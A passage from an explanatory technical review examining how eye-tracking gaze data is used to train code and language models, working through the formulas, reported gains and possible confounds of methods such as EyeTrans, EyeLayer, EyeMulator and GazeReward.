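| Variable declaration (end) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.2, −0.1) | (0.6, 0.5) | (0.76, 0.5) |

If we ignore the learned matrices that turn embeddings into queries and keys, the product of the two nodes' embeddings rises from 0.41 to 0.81, which raises their attention score. Zhang and colleagues want this effect because it should help the network connect two nodes that a programmer looked at in succession.

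The formula doesn't guarantee this effect. If the first entry of the variable's position embedding were −0.2 instead of 0.2, the same jump would make that entry more negative, and the product would fall from 0.17 to 0.09. Two nodes that share a jump share a multiplier, but whether it brings them closer together depends on the signs of the numbers it multiplies. Training can make the jumps useful by adjusting the embeddings, though not necessarily in the way Zhang and colleagues describe.

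Because ReLU never produces a negative number, gaze can enlarge an entry but never shrink it, and a node that nobody looked at keeps its ordinary embedding. In an additional experiment, removing the "1 +" from the formula lowered the F1 score by 33 per cent, because without it a node with no jumps is multiplied by 0 and disappears from the input.

Another of these experiments suggests that the jumps help partly by distinguishing nodes that the ordinary transformer cannot tell apart. The position embedding contains only a node's height, so two variables at the same height enter the ordinary transformer as identical vectors, and a transformer does not represent order by default. Jumps usually make the two vectors different, because a programmer rarely looks at both variables at the same points in the sequence. When Zhang and colleagues removed the position embedding from both networks, the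 ordinary transformer's F1 score dropped by 48 per cent but that of *EyeTrans* by only 13 per cent. They take this as support for including height. It also suggests that the jumps supply some of the structural information that the ordinary network lacks, much of which a program could supply by numbering the nodes.

### Where the 29.91 per cent comes from

The network is very small, with four layers of four attention heads each and vectors of 32 numbers, compared with 2,048 in a small modern language model. Zhang and colleagues trained it from scratch for two tasks. In "functional summarisation", it chooses a method's name, such as "open" or "sort", from a fixed list. In "general code summarisation", it writes a description, using four more layers to produce the words.

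Their best-known result, a 29.91 per cent improvement in choosing names, comes from a version of the task they made deliberately difficult by damaging the semantic embeddings in two ways. Dropout erased a random share of the information, and noise added random numbers to it. The scores below are average precision on a scale of 100, over five training runs. The filtered readings leave out programmers who wrote poor summaries.

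| Readings | Dropout and noise | Ordinary transformer | *EyeTrans* | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Mild (0.1 each) | 96.53 | 99.56 | 3.03 | 3% |
| Filtered | Mild (0.1 each) | 91.90 | 95.61 | 3.71 | 4% |
| All | Heavy (0.5 each) | 46.85 | 53.85 | 7.00 | 15% |
| Filtered | Heavy (0.5 each) | 39.99 | 51.95 | 11.96 | 30% |

On the same filtered readings, the relative gain from gaze falls from 30 per cent under heavy damage to 4 per cent under mild damage, partly because a network that already scores 92 has little room to improve. Gaze closes more of the remaining gap to 100 under mild damage (46 per cent) than under heavy damage (20 per cent). But the mild scores are probably too high for both networks because of how Zhang and colleagues split their data into training and test sets, so neither measure gives a reliable estimate for new code.

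The heavy setting also favours any network with a second source of information, because Zhang and colleagues apply dropout and noise only to the semantic embeddings. The ordinary transformer's only intact input is then the height of each node, while *EyeTrans* also has the jumps that multiply the position embeddings. Arbitrary but consistent node labels might have made the network more robust too.

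The gains in writing descriptions are smaller. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, rose from 62.98 to 64.91 on the filtered readings without dropout or noise. A measure that counts shared pairs of words had the largest relative gain on this task, rising 6.39 per cent from 36.51 to 38.84 on all readings under mild damage.

A more basic limitation in both tasks is that *EyeTrans* needs gaze as an input during testing as well as training, so every method in the test set came with a recording of somebody reading it. The comparison is therefore between a network that has only the code and one that also has the gaze of a person working out a summary. If a method has no gaze recording, all the sums of jumps are 0 and the formula returns the ordinary embeddings. The network would still run, but without the information it learned to use. Zhang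 and colleagues hope that a model of programmers' gaze will eventually supply the missing data, as E-Z Reader did for Sood and colleagues.

### Three bumps over the code

Zhang and colleagues published their raw recordings and model code in the *Reproduction Package for the FSE 2024 Paper "EyeTrans"* (2024). A team that includes three of them reused the data for *EyeLayer* (2026), a module that removes the need for recordings of new code by predicting a gaze distribution from the language model's hidden states. *EyeLayer* also works with pre-trained models that have billions of parameters, whereas *EyeTrans* is a tiny network trained from scratch.

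The module sits between two layers of the language model. It first pools the hidden states of all the tokens into one vector that represents the whole method. From this vector, small networks predict three bell-shaped curves, or Gaussians, over the positions in the text. Each Gaussian *k* has a centre μₖ, a spread σₖ and a weight wₖ, and the three weights add up to 1. Early in training, the centres are near the beginning, middle and end of the text. The predicted share of gaze for the token at position *i* is

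P(i) = Σₖ wₖ · exp(−(i − μₖ)² / 2σₖ²) / Σⱼ exp(−(j − μₖ)² / 2σₖ²)

The denominator makes each Gaussian add up to 1 over the text, so P does too. A Gaussian might be narrow enough to cover just the signature or wide enough to cover the whole method body. The nine numbers describe regions of the text and can't pick out separate words unless a Gaussian is very narrow. So if programmers look at a variable's name and skip the bracket next to it, P will usually give both nearly the same value.

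The module then works out how each hidden state should change. It squeezes the state hᵢ down to a short vector and expands it again, which gives a proposed change Δhᵢ. For hidden states of 2,048 numbers and a short vector of 16, this takes about 65,000 parameters instead of 4.2 million, which limits overfitting. Gaze decides how much of the proposed change each token receives:

Δ̃hᵢ = λ · P(i) · Δhᵢ

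Here λ is a single number learned in training. Finally, the module adds the result to the original hidden state:

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + α · g · Δ̃hᵢ

The constant α is fixed. The gate g is a number that another small network calculates for each text from the average hidden state and properties of P, such as how concentrated it is. The gate starts low, so the module barely affects the pre-trained model at first.

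Suppose a token has the hidden state (0.8, 0.3) and the proposed change is (0.5, −1.0), with λ = 10, g = 0.25 and α = 1. If the token's share of gaze is 0.02, the module adds 5 per cent of the change, and the new state is (0.825, 0.25). If the share is 0.001, it adds only 0.25 per cent, and the state hardly changes. This design leaves a token with no predicted gaze unchanged, unlike designs that multiply hidden states or attention scores directly by gaze, which should make it safer for a pre-trained model.

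However, like Sood and colleagues' saliencies, P shrinks on average as a text gets longer, from 0.02 with 50 tokens to 0.005 with 200. The same λ therefore produces a change four times as large in the shorter text, unless the gate learns to compensate.

Gaze also determines only where the change applies. The proposed change itself comes from parameters that the model learns mainly by training to write better summaries. Those parameters could improve the model even if P were unrelated to where people look.

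### Learning from 625 readings

The module learns its Gaussians from 625 samples, each one programmer's reading of one method. *EyeLayer* counts 64 different methods among them, far fewer than the 162 in Zhang and colleagues' description of the corpus. An alignment loss compares the Gaussians with the recorded fixations. It has five terms, and ε, c and m in the formulas are small constants or margins:

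| What the term encourages | Formula | Human data in it |
|---|---|---|
| Centre in the right place | √((μₖ − μ_human)² + ε) | Average position of the fixations |
| Right width | √((σₖ − σ_target)² + ε) | How widely the fixations scatter |
| Gaze near the tokens people looked at | 1 − (sum of Pₖ(i) in a window around those tokens)² | Which tokens people looked at |
| A curve that isn't flat | max(0, c − KL(uniform ‖ Pₖ)) | None |
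| Gaussians that stay apart | max(0, m − distance between two centres) | None |

Here Pₖ is the share of gaze that Gaussian *k* predicts on its own. For the first four terms, the loss sums the three Gaussians' values, weighted by how much each Gaussian contributes to P.

The first term fits badly with the idea of several separate regions. If a programmer divides all fixations equally between the signature at position 5 and a return statement at position 95, the average position is 50, where the programmer never looked. The first term is smallest when all three centres are there. The separation term pushes the centres apart, but only until they are a distance *m* from one another, and it doesn't use any information about where people looked. Only the third term can draw a Gaussian towards the signature or the return statement. How closely P resembles the recordings therefore depends on the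 weight of each term.

The summarisation data is much larger, with 16,492 pairs of Java methods and descriptions from CodeXGLUE, a standard collection. None of these methods appears in the eye-tracking data. To keep the summaries from dominating training, *EyeLayer* adds a batch of gaze samples after about every 200 steps of summary training. Even with one pair per step, a full pass through the summaries would include only about 82 gaze batches. The researchers therefore end each pass by freezing the language model and training the module alone on all 625 gaze samples.

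When a batch involves both losses, they may pull the module's parameters in opposite directions. The researchers handle this with a method called PCGrad, which compares the gradients of the two losses. If the product of the gradients a and b is negative, the method removes from each the part that opposes the other:

a′ = a − (a · b / b · b) b

If the summarisation gradient is (1, 0) and the gaze gradient is (−1, 1), their plain average is (0, 0.5), and a small step against it would not improve the summaries. Because the gradients' dot product is negative (−1), PCGrad changes the first to (0.5, 0.5) and the second to (0, 1). A small step against their new average, (0.25, 0.75), reduces both losses. PCGrad therefore prevents gaze training from undoing progress on the summaries within a shared step, but it doesn't apply to the separate gaze training at the end of each pass.

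### One Gaussian or three, and in which layer

The clearest results are for Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it on the same summaries with and without the module, and also tried a version that predicts one Gaussian instead of three. They scored the models on 1,095 test methods:

| Version | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without the module | 14.31 | 22.12 | 27.45 |
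| One Gaussian, early layer | 14.30 | 21.64 | 27.55 |
| One Gaussian, late layer | 14.63 | 20.82 | 26.10 |
| Three Gaussians, layer 13 | 16.18 | 23.51 | 29.33 |

With three Gaussians, BLEU-4 rises by 1.87 points, or 13 per cent. *EyeLayer* reports its largest gain, 13.17 per cent, for a different model, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters. In one example, the baseline describes a Java method as trying to create a subscription, while the model with the module correctly adds that the method uses a mapper function to handle it.

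The version with one Gaussian is more informative about gaze. It has the same mechanism for changing hidden states, yet it is no better than ordinary fine-tuning overall. In the late layer it gains 0.32 points in BLEU-4 but loses 1.30 in ROUGE-L and 1.35 in METEOR. Adding a small trainable module and eye-tracking data is evidently not enough to improve on fine-tuning. *EyeLayer* argues that one Gaussian can represent only a narrow focus or a wide one, whereas programmers look at several separate places. This is plausible, but three Gaussians also allow more flexibility in which hidden states are changed, with or without human data. Training the three-Gaussian version without the gaze samples would separate these explanations, but the ablation doesn't include that test.

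The module's position matters about as much as its design. The researchers inserted it at different points in Llama's 16 layers and found that performance tended to improve with depth, with a dip around layer 4 and a peak at layer 13. Their explanation is that around layer 4 the model is still turning words into larger units of meaning, so disturbing this process hurts performance. By layer 13, the meaning of the code has largely formed, but the model still has three layers in which to use the change.

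Dong and colleagues' experiment with a search system fits this account, since multiplying gaze into attention did little harm in the last layer but a lot in all 24. However, *EyeLayer* reports only one score per layer, not how much scores vary between training runs, so a dip at a single layer could be chance. The explanation also came after the result. The score of 16.18 comes from the best layer, so it probably overstates the gain.

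### Can later words influence earlier ones?

Llama and Qwen generate text from left to right, and each token may use information only from the tokens before it. The module in *EyeLayer* pools the hidden states of the whole text into one vector and uses that vector to change the hidden state of every token, so information from later tokens can reach earlier ones. *EyeLayer* states that the module preserves the left-to-right order because it leaves the attention calculation unchanged, but this information travels outside attention, through the pooled vector.

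During training, the model receives the code and the correct summary as one text and learns to predict each word of the summary from the text before it. If the pooled vector includes the summary, it can leak information about later words to the positions where the model is supposed to predict them.

As published, the equations in *EyeLayer* allow the words of the summary to be included in both the pooled vector and the average used by the gate. The pooled vector is an average over all positions in the text except padding and special tokens, and the gate's is a plain average over every position. But *EyeLayer* calls the pooled vector a "code-level embedding" and describes the positions as code tokens, so the researchers may have intended to leave the summary out and done so in their program.

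If the leak exists, it can carry only a little information, because everything that passes from later words to earlier ones has to fit into the three centres, three spreads and three weights, plus the gate. An optional factor in the formula for the pooled vector also reduces a token's influence by 5 per cent for each step of distance. If distance is measured from the start of the text, a summary word after 100 tokens of code has less than 1 per cent of the first token's influence. The gate's average has no such factor, so information would leak more easily through the gate.

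A leak of this kind can't directly inflate the test scores, because the model writes those summaries without the correct ones in its input. It would more likely lower them, since the model would have learned to rely on information that is missing when it writes. A related problem could arise because language models normally save time by storing their results for earlier tokens and processing only the newest one at each step. If the module pooled over that single token, P would equal 1, perhaps a hundred times higher than in training. A working program presumably calculates the Gaussians once, from the code, and reuses them for the whole summary.

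In a left-to-right model, the hidden states for a method's first line normally contain nothing about the lines below it. Even with the summary left out, the module changes those states according to a vector that represents the whole method. This is legitimate because the code is complete before the model starts writing, but the module may help for reasons unrelated to gaze.

A result from CodeBERT, an older model that reads code in both directions, helps rule some of this out. CodeBERT processes only the code, and a separate network writes the summary, so the correct summary never enters the pooled vector. Even without the module, CodeBERT can use the last line of code when it processes the first. Adding the module still raised its BLEU-4 score by 1.04 points, from 14.35 to 15.39, compared with a gain of 1.87 points for Llama.

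## Can gaze steer training without touching the architecture?

*EyeLayer* needs a module inside the language model, and everything the model writes passes through it. Gaze-weighted training leaves the model as it is and changes only how much each token counts while the model learns. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model predicts every token from the ones before it, and all tokens count equally. A gaze-weighted loss gives each token *j* a weight w:

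L = −Σⱼ wⱼ · ln P(xⱼ | earlier tokens)

P is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If P is 0.5, the token adds 0.69 to the loss without weighting and 1.18 with a weight of 1.7. The finished model doesn't use these loss weights, so it runs at its usual speed and needs no gaze data for new code.

*EYEMULATOR* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026; first version 2025) applies this idea to three code models with 1 to 1.3 billion parameters. The gaze data comes from the 27 programmers in the *EyeTrans* corpus, but the models train on CodeXGLUE, which has no gaze data. *EYEMULATOR* therefore has to use recordings from a few methods to set weights for thousands of others.

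### How often do people look at a loop?

EyeMulator (the name of the method) does this by averaging over kinds of token. A parser labels each token with its role in the syntax tree, such as "loop", "parameter" or "variable declaration". For each class, the researchers count the fixations it received and compare them with the number of tokens of that class that were available to look at. They treat the result as a series of hits and misses and describe it with a Beta distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a probability. The two parameters and the mean are

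α = fixations + 1

β = tokens − fixations + 1

E[θ] = α / (α + β)

α is 7,876 and β is 4,876 for loops, so the mean is 7,876 / 12,752, or 0.62. Adding one to each count matters only for rare classes. A class with two tokens and no fixations gets an estimate of 0.25, where a plain ratio would give 0.

The 0.62 is the number of fixations per token, not strictly a probability, because three fixations on one loop count the same as one fixation on each of three loops. A class that people returned to often enough could have more fixations than tokens, which would make β negative.

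The averaging also removes most of what an eye-tracker could reveal about a particular program. Every loop gets 0.62, whether it does the method's main work or prints a list. The recordings are reduced to one number for each of 19 classes, plus counts of how often people looked from one class to another.

### One weight by hand

The weight of a token is the sum of a base value, a rarity bonus and the gaze estimate:

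w = 1 + 1 / ln(f + 2) + E[θ]

Here *f* is a frequency count. The main text counts the pattern of classes the token belongs to, while the printed algorithm counts the token itself. Taking the count for loops as 7,876, the bonus is 1 / ln(7,878), or 0.11, and the weight is 1 + 0.11 + 0.62 = 1.73. The other two rows below use an invented gaze estimate of 0.10 for a class that people mostly ignored:

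| Token | Base | Rarity bonus | Gaze estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, counted 7,876 times | 1 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 1.73 |
| Ignored class, pattern counted 5 times | 1 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 1.61 |
| Ignored class, pattern never counted | 1 | 1.44 | 0.10 | 2.54 |

Programmers hardly looked at the token with the largest weight in the table. The gaze estimate can't normally exceed 1, but the rarity bonus reaches 1.44 for anything missing from the counts. If *f* counts patterns in the scanpaths, as the main text suggests, the bonus even adds weight to tokens in places where people seldom looked.

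When a tokeniser splits a name into several pieces, each piece gets the full weight of the name. A long identifier split into four pieces therefore counts four times, which gives rare names another advantage unrelated to gaze.

### Made-up scanpaths and a preference

The second part of the method uses the order of fixations. Zhang and colleagues count how often programmers' eyes moved from one class to another. The programmers looked at a conditional statement 13,222 times and moved from there to a loop 6,026 times, or about 46 per cent of the time. The researchers do the same for sequences of three classes and discard any that occur fewer than five times.

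A program uses these counts to generate a scanpath for each new piece of code. It first samples the share of tokens that the simulated reader will look at. For a method of 60 tokens and a share of 0.4, the path has 24 tokens. The program divides these 24 places among the classes according to their gaze estimates. It then fills them greedily, first with common sequences of three classes, then with pairs, then with single tokens, and keeps each sequence within a limited number of lines.

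The path feeds into direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that normally trains chatbots on pairs of answers. For a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected one y₋, the loss is

L_DPO = −ln S(k · [ln(P(y₊) / P₀(y₊)) − ln(P(y₋) / P₀(y₋))])

P is the probability the model now gives an answer, P₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and k is a constant. S is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When training starts, the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With k = 1, the loss falls to 0.41 if training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and doesn't change the probability of the other.

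In EyeMulator, the "preferred answer" is the tokens on the made-up path, and the "rejected answer" is the rest of the same program. This is an odd use of the method because a chatbot's rejected answer is normally worse than the preferred one. Here, the closing brackets that a reader skips are as correct as the variable names, and the program won't run without them. The preference loss falls when the model becomes less sure of the brackets. That loss has only a tenth of the main loss's weight, which may be why this does no visible damage.

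Both losses are based on how well the model predicts a token, and neither uses its attention weights directly, although the stated aim is to make its attention more like a programmer's. This mismatch is greatest in summarisation, where the model has to produce English. Gaze is estimated for each class of Java syntax, and English words have no such class. Gaze can therefore add weight to the Java code in the prompt, but it is unclear how it could indicate which words of the summary matter.

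### Gains of 30 points, and models that don't stop

The reported gains are far larger than anything from attention supervision or gaze reweighting. Each cell shows the score after ordinary fine-tuning, followed by the score with EyeMulator:

| Model | Completing Java (hybrid exact match) | Java to C# (CodeBLEU) | Summaries (METEOR) | Summaries (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | 47.66 → 79.90 | 52.07 → 86.42 | 29.06 → 33.41 | 20.78 → 41.09 |
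| Llama-3.2 | 50.85 → 77.96 | 71.88 → 83.25 | 27.05 → 30.69 | 18.27 → 38.84 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 49.40 → 78.91 | 58.69 → 86.34 | 22.81 → 33.92 | 15.12 → 41.68 |

It would be remarkable if 19 averages from 27 students did this, and the numbers suggest a duller explanation. Hybrid exact match gives half a point when the output equals the correct answer and another half when one text is part of the other. All three baselines score close to 50 on completion. If half their outputs had been exactly right and half worthless, their CodeBLEU scores on the same task should also have been around 50, but these lie between 14 and 19. Most of the outputs probably overlapped with the answer without matching it. (As printed, the formula gives credit only when the output is a fragment of the answer. The program may count the reverse too.)

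An output can overlap with the reference without matching it if the model writes the right thing and then keeps going, as baselines do in the published examples. In one, the baseline finishes a C# method and adds a stray "return -2". In another, it summarises a Java method and continues with "Never returns an empty string. Never returns a non-empty string." The summary scores fit this pattern. ROUGE-L, which as used here drops sharply when there are surplus words, roughly doubles or more over the baseline. METEOR depends mostly on how much of the reference is covered, and it rises by only about four points for StarCoder and Llama.

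*EyeLayer* uses the same Llama model, and its best version scored 29.33 on METEOR and 23.51 on ROUGE-L. EyeMulator's summaries score only slightly higher on METEOR but 15 points higher on ROUGE-L, as one would expect if they contained about the same information as *EyeLayer*'s but ended sooner.

The rarity bonus may be why gaze weights teach a model to stop. The marker that ends a text occurs once per example and belongs to no syntax class, so it might get the maximum bonus. This is a guess, but the researchers' tests of Llama on completion are consistent with it. Removing the rarity bonus lowered the score from 77.96 to 56.02, close to the baseline's 50.85, while removing the gaze estimate lowered it only to 75.62. The researchers also list a baseline with random weights, but the tables in this version give no score for it.

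Completion scores differed greatly depending on which of the corpus's two tasks the gaze data came from. In the reading task, students saw code with ready-made summaries, and in the writing task they wrote their own. Over five kinds of code, the average score was 52.81 with gaze from the reading task and 82.80 with gaze from the writing task, against 48.90 for the baseline. Zhang and colleagues conclude that writing is more like completing code. But both sets of gaze data go through the same formula, in which gaze can change the weights only modestly. The 30-point gap looks more like the result of one run learning to stop generating and the other not, and repeating the training with several seeds would show whether that is so.

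A better score also doesn't always mean better code. In the translation example, the original method searches a list for the record with a given ID. EyeMulator's version calls `records.IndexOf(sid)`, which looks for the number itself in a list of records and won't find it. The researchers present this as recognising the method's intent. The baseline's version is wrong too, because it never increases its counter.

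### What a stronger baseline leaves

A revised version of the study tests six models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on the same three tasks with two amounts of training data. Training with gaze gives better results in all 36 comparisons. The gains are largest in completion and translation, and small in summarisation.

The 36 results are for selected configurations rather than one fixed in advance, which inflates the size of the gains. But selection probably can't explain why all 36 beat the baseline. If training with gaze had no effect, the best of three versions would beat a single baseline run about three times in four, and 36 wins out of 36 would still be very unlikely. Something in the method seems to help consistently, whether or not it is the human gaze data.

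Training with gaze data helps much less than it first appeared to. In the first version of the paper, it raised Llama-3.2's completion score from 50.85 to 77.96, a gain of 27 points. In the revision, it raises the score from 81.94 to 85.13, a gain of 3. The comparison is rough, because the training data changed and the measure may have changed too. Taken at face value, though, ordinary fine-tuning in the revision beats the gaze-trained model of the first version, so fine-tuning the baseline properly would have produced most of the original gain.

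Some of the other small models in the revision have exact-match scores above 99 per cent. No model of this size can predict the rest of an unfamiliar Java method that accurately, so the prompts must nearly determine the answers. In an example from the published version, the prompt contains a method for writing text to a file, complete except for its last few brackets, and the model's output starts the method again from the first line. If the expected answer also includes the code in the prompt, the task is mostly copying. Duplicates between the training and test data could also produce such high scores. Whatever the cause, scores this close to 100 per cent leave almost no room to measure what gaze adds.

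### A reward every 20 batches

An earlier project by much of the same team used gaze less often during training. In *Enhancing Code LLM Training with Programmer Attention*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tune CodeT5, an encoder-decoder model for code, with a method they call HumanLLM. They say the recordings come from 15 professional developers reading 120 Java methods, but the title of the study they cite for the data refers to student programmers.

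They first enlarge the set of tokens that count as looked at. If a programmer fixated an identifier, they add every other identifier within three lines, because, they say, more than 95 per cent of shifts in attention stay within that distance. But a shift to a nearby line doesn't mean that the reader looked at everything of the same type there, and in code full of identifiers one fixation can mark dozens of them. They then give each token in the enlarged set two labels, one for which of 20 common gaze patterns it belongs to and one for its place in the reading order.

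Training proceeds normally for 20 batches. The model then gets a batch of the gaze data, and a reward R measures how well its predictions match the labels. The researchers add this to the usual loss:

L_total = L_CE + αR

Training minimizes the total, so if α is positive, R must be a penalty for disagreeing with programmers, despite its name. The setup resembles the side tasks in Klerke and colleagues' work on sentence compression, with the gaze task appearing in about one batch in 21.

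On a tenth of CodeXGLUE's Java summaries and with a single seed, the results were as follows:

| Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | HumanLLM |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 5.36 | 10.32 |
| ROUGE-L | 10.80 | 14.91 |
| METEOR | 7.22 | 12.88 |
| CodeBLEU | 8.51 | 15.67 |
| of which syntax | 3.06 | 5.73 |
| of which data flow | 18.01 | 32.98 |

BLEU nearly doubles, but from a very low starting point. In *EyeLayer*'s experiments, CodeBERT, an older model, scored 14.35 on a BLEU measure without any gaze data, using a sample of CodeXGLUE's Java summaries of about the same size. BLEU calculations can differ between studies, but hardly enough to explain a gap of nine points. The CodeT5 baseline had evidently learned the task badly, and HumanLLM had learned it somewhat better. With a baseline this weak, almost any change to the training could help, including the extra batches.

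Zhang and colleagues' headline result is a gain of 7.16 points in CodeBLEU, which compares two programs in four ways. It counts shared sequences of tokens, counts them again with more weight on programming keywords, compares the syntax trees, and compares how values flow between variables. But a summary such as "Returns the SQL query with the values of the parameters set" has no variables and no Java syntax tree. A parser given this sentence can only report errors and recover fragments, and two sentences that share more words will tend to share more of these fragments.

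If the four parts of CodeBLEU are weighted equally, as is usual, data flow accounts for just over half of the 7.16 points. The scored text contains no variables, so the data-flow result can't be evidence that gaze helps the model track them, although the researchers interpret it that way. On completion and translation, where the output is code and CodeBLEU is appropriate, HumanLLM scored slightly below its baseline.

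### Simulated programmers

The gaze statistics in EyeMulator still come from recordings. *ScanCoder* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) replaces most of these recordings with a simulated programmer. It adjusts ACT-R, a general computer model of human memory and attention from psychology, to a small amount of eye-tracking data, then uses it to generate any number of scanpaths, as E-Z Reader does for prose. Fine-tuning gives more weight to tokens that the simulation marks as important and also takes account of the order in which it reaches them. The recordings are of people reading C++, but the tests are in Java.

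The gains are up to 41.66 points in completion, measured by a variant of BLEU that ignores sequences found in almost all code, and up to 21.93 points in summarisation, measured by BERTScore, which compares meanings. The models have 1 to 8 billion parameters. The *ScanCoder* abstract in the conference programme gives the gains as 39 and 22 per cent instead. That wording is probably loose, because a percentage gain differs from a gain in points (a 39 per cent gain on a score of 20 is about 8 points).

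These figures are very close to EyeMulator's largest gains on the same two measures, which were 39.25 and 22.92 points. So a simulated reader of C++ improves Java models about as much as 27 people who read Java. ScanCoder presents this as evidence that reading patterns carry over between languages. But the gains could also be similar because both methods owe most of their improvement to something they share, such as uneven weights or a weak baseline. The research teams also overlap, so the agreement isn't an independent replication.

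*CogAdapt* (2026) relies less directly on eye-tracking. It combines data on people's attention with EEG recordings of their brain activity, then compares both with a code model's internal responses to the same programs. This comparison produces a general guide to which programs and regions of code need more processing, which is used to fine-tune the model. As with EyeMulator, the finished model needs only a prompt.

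### Gaze in a reward model

For chatbots, researchers have put gaze into the stage of training where a model learns what people prefer. Annotators compare two answers to a prompt, and a reward model learns to give a higher score r to the one they chose. It converts the scores into a probability:

P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If two answers score 2.0 and 1.2, the first has a 69 per cent chance of being preferred. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Gaze can influence the chatbot this way even though the chatbot never receives gaze data.

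GazeReward, which Lee and colleagues later modified, was the first attempt to steer training with predicted gaze without changing the architecture. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) run the prompt and the answer through one of two gaze predictors. Depending on the predictor, they get between one and five values per token. The full set is first fixation duration, total reading time, the number of fixations, the share of readers who look at the word, and go-past time, which is the time from first reaching a word until the eyes move beyond it to the right. The loss and the underlying language model stay the same, so only the input changes.

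Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report accuracy gains of over 10 per cent across several preference datasets. They argue that preference labels are expensive and that annotators often disagree, whereas eye movements provide feedback without asking anyone for an opinion. The OneStop recordings show that readers' gaze depends on their skill and on what they have been told to look for, so the paper's claim that eye-tracking doesn't suffer from human biases is too strong.

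A bigger gap between the argument and the experiment is that nobody tracked the annotators' eyes while they compared the answers. The predictors were trained on gaze data from people reading ordinary texts, and they produce the same values for an answer whether annotators preferred or rejected it. Any benefit must therefore come from general information about which words take effort to read.

Lee and colleagues, whose November 2026 study spreads each token's reading time over its neighbours, provide a useful test of how much the human details matter. They compared five ways of assigning the predicted times, all with Llama 3, a separate gaze sequence and the OASST1 conversations:

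| How the model assigns reading time | Accuracy (six runs) |
|---|---|
| All to the token itself, as in GazeReward | 69.2 ± 4.9 |
| Evenly, up to one token left and four right | 70.2 ± 1.2 |
| Fixed curve, four times as wide on the right | 71.5 ± 2.3 |
| Learned curve, same width on both sides | 74.2 ± 1.9 |
| Learned curve, separate widths | 74.8 ± 1.3 |

The fixed curve, which imitates human vision, beat GazeReward's version by 2.2 points, but the runs vary so much that this difference could be chance. A learned curve gained five points or more, with almost no difference between symmetrical curves and ones lopsided like human vision. The gain came from letting the model learn the amount of blurring.

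They repeated the main comparison on two more datasets. On UltraFeedback, with about 64,000 examples, accuracy rose from 65.7 to 74.2 per cent, and the runs varied too little for chance to explain the gain. On HelpSteer2, with about 7,600 examples, it rose from 59.5 to 62.6 per cent, where guessing would score 50. The researchers suspect HelpSteer2 is harder because it offers only two answers per prompt, while the other datasets let them pair the best-rated answer with the worst. The learned curve on HelpSteer2 was wider on the left, the opposite of human vision.

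The larger gain on the larger dataset fits poorly with the theory that gaze makes up for scarce data. But this comparison also lacks a gaze-free baseline, so the original version could also have scored low on UltraFeedback because unblurred gaze values interfere with the reward model. Blurring would then help by reducing that interference.

They also describe a 2025 study by Galliamov, Titov and Pershin, which found that gaze made this kind of training more efficient while performance stayed the same. This benefit is more modest and perhaps more believable, since a rough hint about which words matter could help a model learn the same things faster.

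### Letting gaze pick the winner

Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of texts labelled by which is better, without needing a reward model. In *The Pupil Becomes the Master*, Kiegeland and colleagues (2024) derive these preferences from readers' eye movements. They use them to tune a language model for controlled sentiment generation, in which it has to write text with a chosen positive or negative tone, and conclude that gaze can be a valuable signal. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues object that the approach is tied to one task and dataset, and that ranking texts by gaze uses little of the information in the recordings.

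Ranking also requires a rule for what a long look means. Someone may linger on a sentence because it is moving or because it is badly written, and the eye-tracker can record the same viewing time in both cases. For sentiment, a rule that works on one set of texts could easily fail on another.

Bondar and colleagues keep the human labels and add gaze to them. They argue that DPO misses the nuances of people's judgement because it records only which of two texts a person preferred. A sentence with one misplaced word is marked as rejected in the same way as gibberish. They report gains on CoLA, a grammar test, where gaze is easier to interpret than in most tasks because a long reading time is some evidence that a sentence is ungrammatical.

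## Do the gains come from human gaze, or would other numbers do?

Most of the results so far compare a network trained with gaze data to the same network trained without it. This comparison can't show that the gaze data contributed anything, because adding it also adds a second training target, extra parameters or new settings to tune. A control condition keeps these additions but replaces the human numbers with ones no reader produced, such as random values or word frequencies. If the gain remains, it didn't depend on the eye-tracking recordings.

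### What else could produce a gain

The most general rival explanation is regularisation, which means anything that stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. A network trained on a few thousand tweets may put nearly all its attention on a word or two that happened to appear with the right label. Barrett and colleagues saw something like this in their network without gaze, which attended to only one or two stretches of each sentence. A penalty that pulls attention towards any fairly even list of numbers would discourage this. Replacing the gaze values with random numbers in the same range tests whether regularisation explains the gains.

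The gains may also come from word frequency, which gaze partly reflects because readers look longer at rare words. Replacing each gaze value with a frequency score tests this only partly, because reading times also depend on other properties of a word.

Building a gaze predictor into a network makes the network larger, and larger networks often do better. An untrained copy of the predictor has the same number of parameters but contains no human data, so comparing the two versions separates the effect of the gaze data from the effect of size.

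Extra tuning is harder to spot in a table of results. A gaze method has settings that the plain network lacks, such as the weight of the gaze loss. Researchers who try more settings and keep the best one will tend to get a higher score even if gaze does nothing. The remedy is to tune the control just as thoroughly.

Leakage occurs when the test data contains something that was also in the training data. Random numbers don't always expose it. If every copy of a text carries the same random numbers in both training and testing, the network can use them to identify the text. A proper test keeps all copies of a text in either the training set or the test set, or draws new random numbers for each copy.

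### How much of each gain a control recovers

The share of a gain that a control recovers is

share = (control score − plain score) / (gaze score − plain score)

It is 0 per cent if the control does no better than the plain network and 100 per cent if it does as well as gaze. A negative share means the control made the network worse. The table applies this to studies of text and code in which gaze raised the score:

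| Study and measure | Control | Plain | Control score | Gaze | Arithmetic | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues, mean F1 | Word frequency | 60.92 | 61.88 | 62.67 | 0.96 / 1.75 | 55% |
| Sood and colleagues, paraphrasing, 50,000 examples | Untrained saliency model | 24.62 | 25.26 | 26.24 | 0.64 / 1.62 | 40% |
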